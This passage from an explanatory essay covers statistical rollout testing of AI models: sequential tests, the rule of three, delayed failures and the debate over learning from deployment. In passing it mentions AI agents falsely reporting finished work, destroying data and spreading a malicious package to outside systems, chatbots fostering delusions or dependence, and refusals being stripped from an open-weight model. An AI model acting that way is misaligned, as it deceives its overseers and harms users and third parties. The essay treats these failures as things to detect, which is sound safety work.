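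A developer can use a simple sequential test to check whether a new version fails three times as often as the old one. Suppose both versions handle equal numbers of sessions. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the new version fails, and halves it whenever the old version fails. If the versions are equally good, the score's expected value stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can therefore check the score after every failure and stop the rollout when it reaches 20. This would happen if the first eight failures all came from the new version. If the new version does fail three times as often, the test takes about 25 failures on average.

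That is reasonable for false reports of finished work but far too slow for destroyed data. For severe failures, the developer can decide in advance to stop at the first confirmed case. The rule of three still applies, because a clean record requires every planned session to pass.

If the developer makes a fix and restarts after each stop, it may eventually get a clean run by luck. Suppose the true rate is at the rule-of-three limit and none of the fixes work. Each run then has a 5% chance of being clean, so ten runs have a 40% chance of producing at least one clean run. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) studies how much more testing a system needs after engineers remove a fault found during testing. An AI developer should at least report how many times it restarted.

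Clustering affects sequential tests too. Zhao and colleagues point out that these tests give too many false alarms if they treat one person's sessions as independent. Uber corrects for this by splitting users into groups and measuring how much the result changes when it leaves out each group in turn. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who assumes independence and sees a clean record can reach the highest confidence that their earlier beliefs allow.

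Lindon and colleagues also warn against monitoring only averages. Two versions of Netflix's software can have the same average delay before a film starts, even if one makes a few viewers wait much longer. They therefore compare the whole distribution of delays. Average user ratings of an AI model can similarly hide a few very bad responses.

### Failures that take weeks to develop

More users can't substitute for more time if a failure develops slowly. Suppose a chatbot begins to reinforce some users' delusions after four weeks of regular conversation. At the end of the four-week rollout described above, the service has a million users, but only the first 1,000 have used it for four weeks. If none of them has been affected, the rule of three excludes only rates above 3 in 1,000 users. At that rate, 3,000 of the million users would eventually be affected.

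To do better, the developer could hold the rollout at 50,000 users until all of them have had at least four weeks of use. A clean record would then rule out rates above 1 in 17,000, about 60 people in a million. Users who leave early don't count towards the 50,000, and they may leave because something has gone wrong.

*Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (Lindon and Kallus, 2026) studies experiments in which users join at different times and results arrive late. One example is a memory leak, a fault that gradually uses up a device's memory until the software crashes, which can take minutes on some devices and hours on others. The method compares how many devices would have crashed by a given time under each version of the software, and engineers can check the results continuously. In a real Netflix test, it detected an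 increase in crashes almost immediately.

Early results can also be misleading. In a simulation by Lindon and Kallus, the new version looks better at first because its benefits arrive sooner, but the old version overtakes it later. A companion chatbot could also look better at first if it cheers users up in the first week but makes them dependent by the fifth. Lindon and Kallus suggest that researchers will often have to keep watching until every user has been in the experiment for a period fixed in advance. It is still sensible to stop early because of harm, but not because of good results.

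### The dispute over learning from deployment

All of this assumes that it is acceptable for developers to use the public to find failures. Lindon and colleagues defend the practice for ordinary software. They argue that a test environment that fully copies the live service is difficult and perhaps impossible to maintain, so some defects will reach users, and it is better if a small group encounters them first. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI similarly argued for deploying successively more powerful AI systems and learning from how they operate in the real world.

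The incidents inside Anthropic and OpenAI support the claim that developers learn from deployment, since the companies' earlier tests had missed the behaviour. But critics can accept that claim and still object to who bears the harm when something goes wrong. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) argues that decisions about the most serious risks of AI must not be left to unelected technology leaders. Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that how safe any critical system needs to be depends on what risk society finds acceptable, usually as judged by regulators.

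Staging a release reduces the number of people at risk but doesn't eliminate the risk. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020), a paper on canary tests, acknowledges that users in the test still experience defects, and concludes that engineers should detect them in real time and stop the test as soon as possible. For Netflix, the harm is usually a slow or interrupted film, whereas an AI agent can destroy someone's work before anyone can stop it.

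Defenders can reply that delay does harm too. Li and colleagues note that companies releasing thousands of features a year lose a lot overall by releasing beneficial ones slowly. Developers can also ask pilot participants for consent, tell them about known failures and compensate them for damage. This seems a good answer for users, but it doesn't help people who never agreed to take part, such as the owners of the 15 outside systems that installed the malicious package from Claude Mythos 5, or the target of the suspected romance scam in OpenAI's study.

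The defenders have the better argument about discovery, and the critics about third parties. A budget for harm would be a practical way to act on both arguments, but only if it includes harm to third parties. Li and colleagues define cost mainly as a negative effect on the business, so a failure that pleases the user and injures a stranger could count as a success. Somebody other than the developer should also have a say in the size of the budget.

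### Where a pilot is the wrong tool

A pilot makes sense only if the developer can tolerate the first failure. Hamlet and Taylor observe that catastrophic failures may be so infrequent that users discover them only when it is too late, and that directed tests are the only way to attack them. If a single failure would do more harm than the whole budget allows, stopping at the first one is no protection. Directed tests can't bound the failure rate either, so the developer has to reduce the harm such a failure can do before letting anyone use the system. For example, an agent with access to the only copy of a company's records isn't suitable for a pilot, but it may well be if it works on a copy and there is a backup it has no permission to delete. In the worked example, good backups could turn a $100,000 loss into an hour of inconvenience, and ordinary use could then reveal the fault with little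 harm.

Publishing a model's weights rules out a staged rollout, because the developer can't recall copies that people have downloaded or monitor how they use them. The developer should run a pilot on its own servers first, but that tests only the model as the developer runs it. After publication, people can retrain the model or remove its tendency to refuse, as researchers did with the open-weight Qwen 3 4B. Red teams therefore have to test modified versions before publication, and the developer has to judge whether it could accept the worst of them.

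A pilot also provides little evidence about failures that only hostile users trigger. If one member of the public in 10,000 would attack the model, a random sample of 1,000 users has a 90% chance of including no attackers. Attackers are probably even rarer among volunteers and selected customers. After release, attackers can share methods that work, so a failure that was absent for months may suddenly become common. The rule of three doesn't account for this because it assumes a constant failure rate. For these failures, the developer should put nearly all its effort into red-teaming, and continue it after release for as long as people can use the model.
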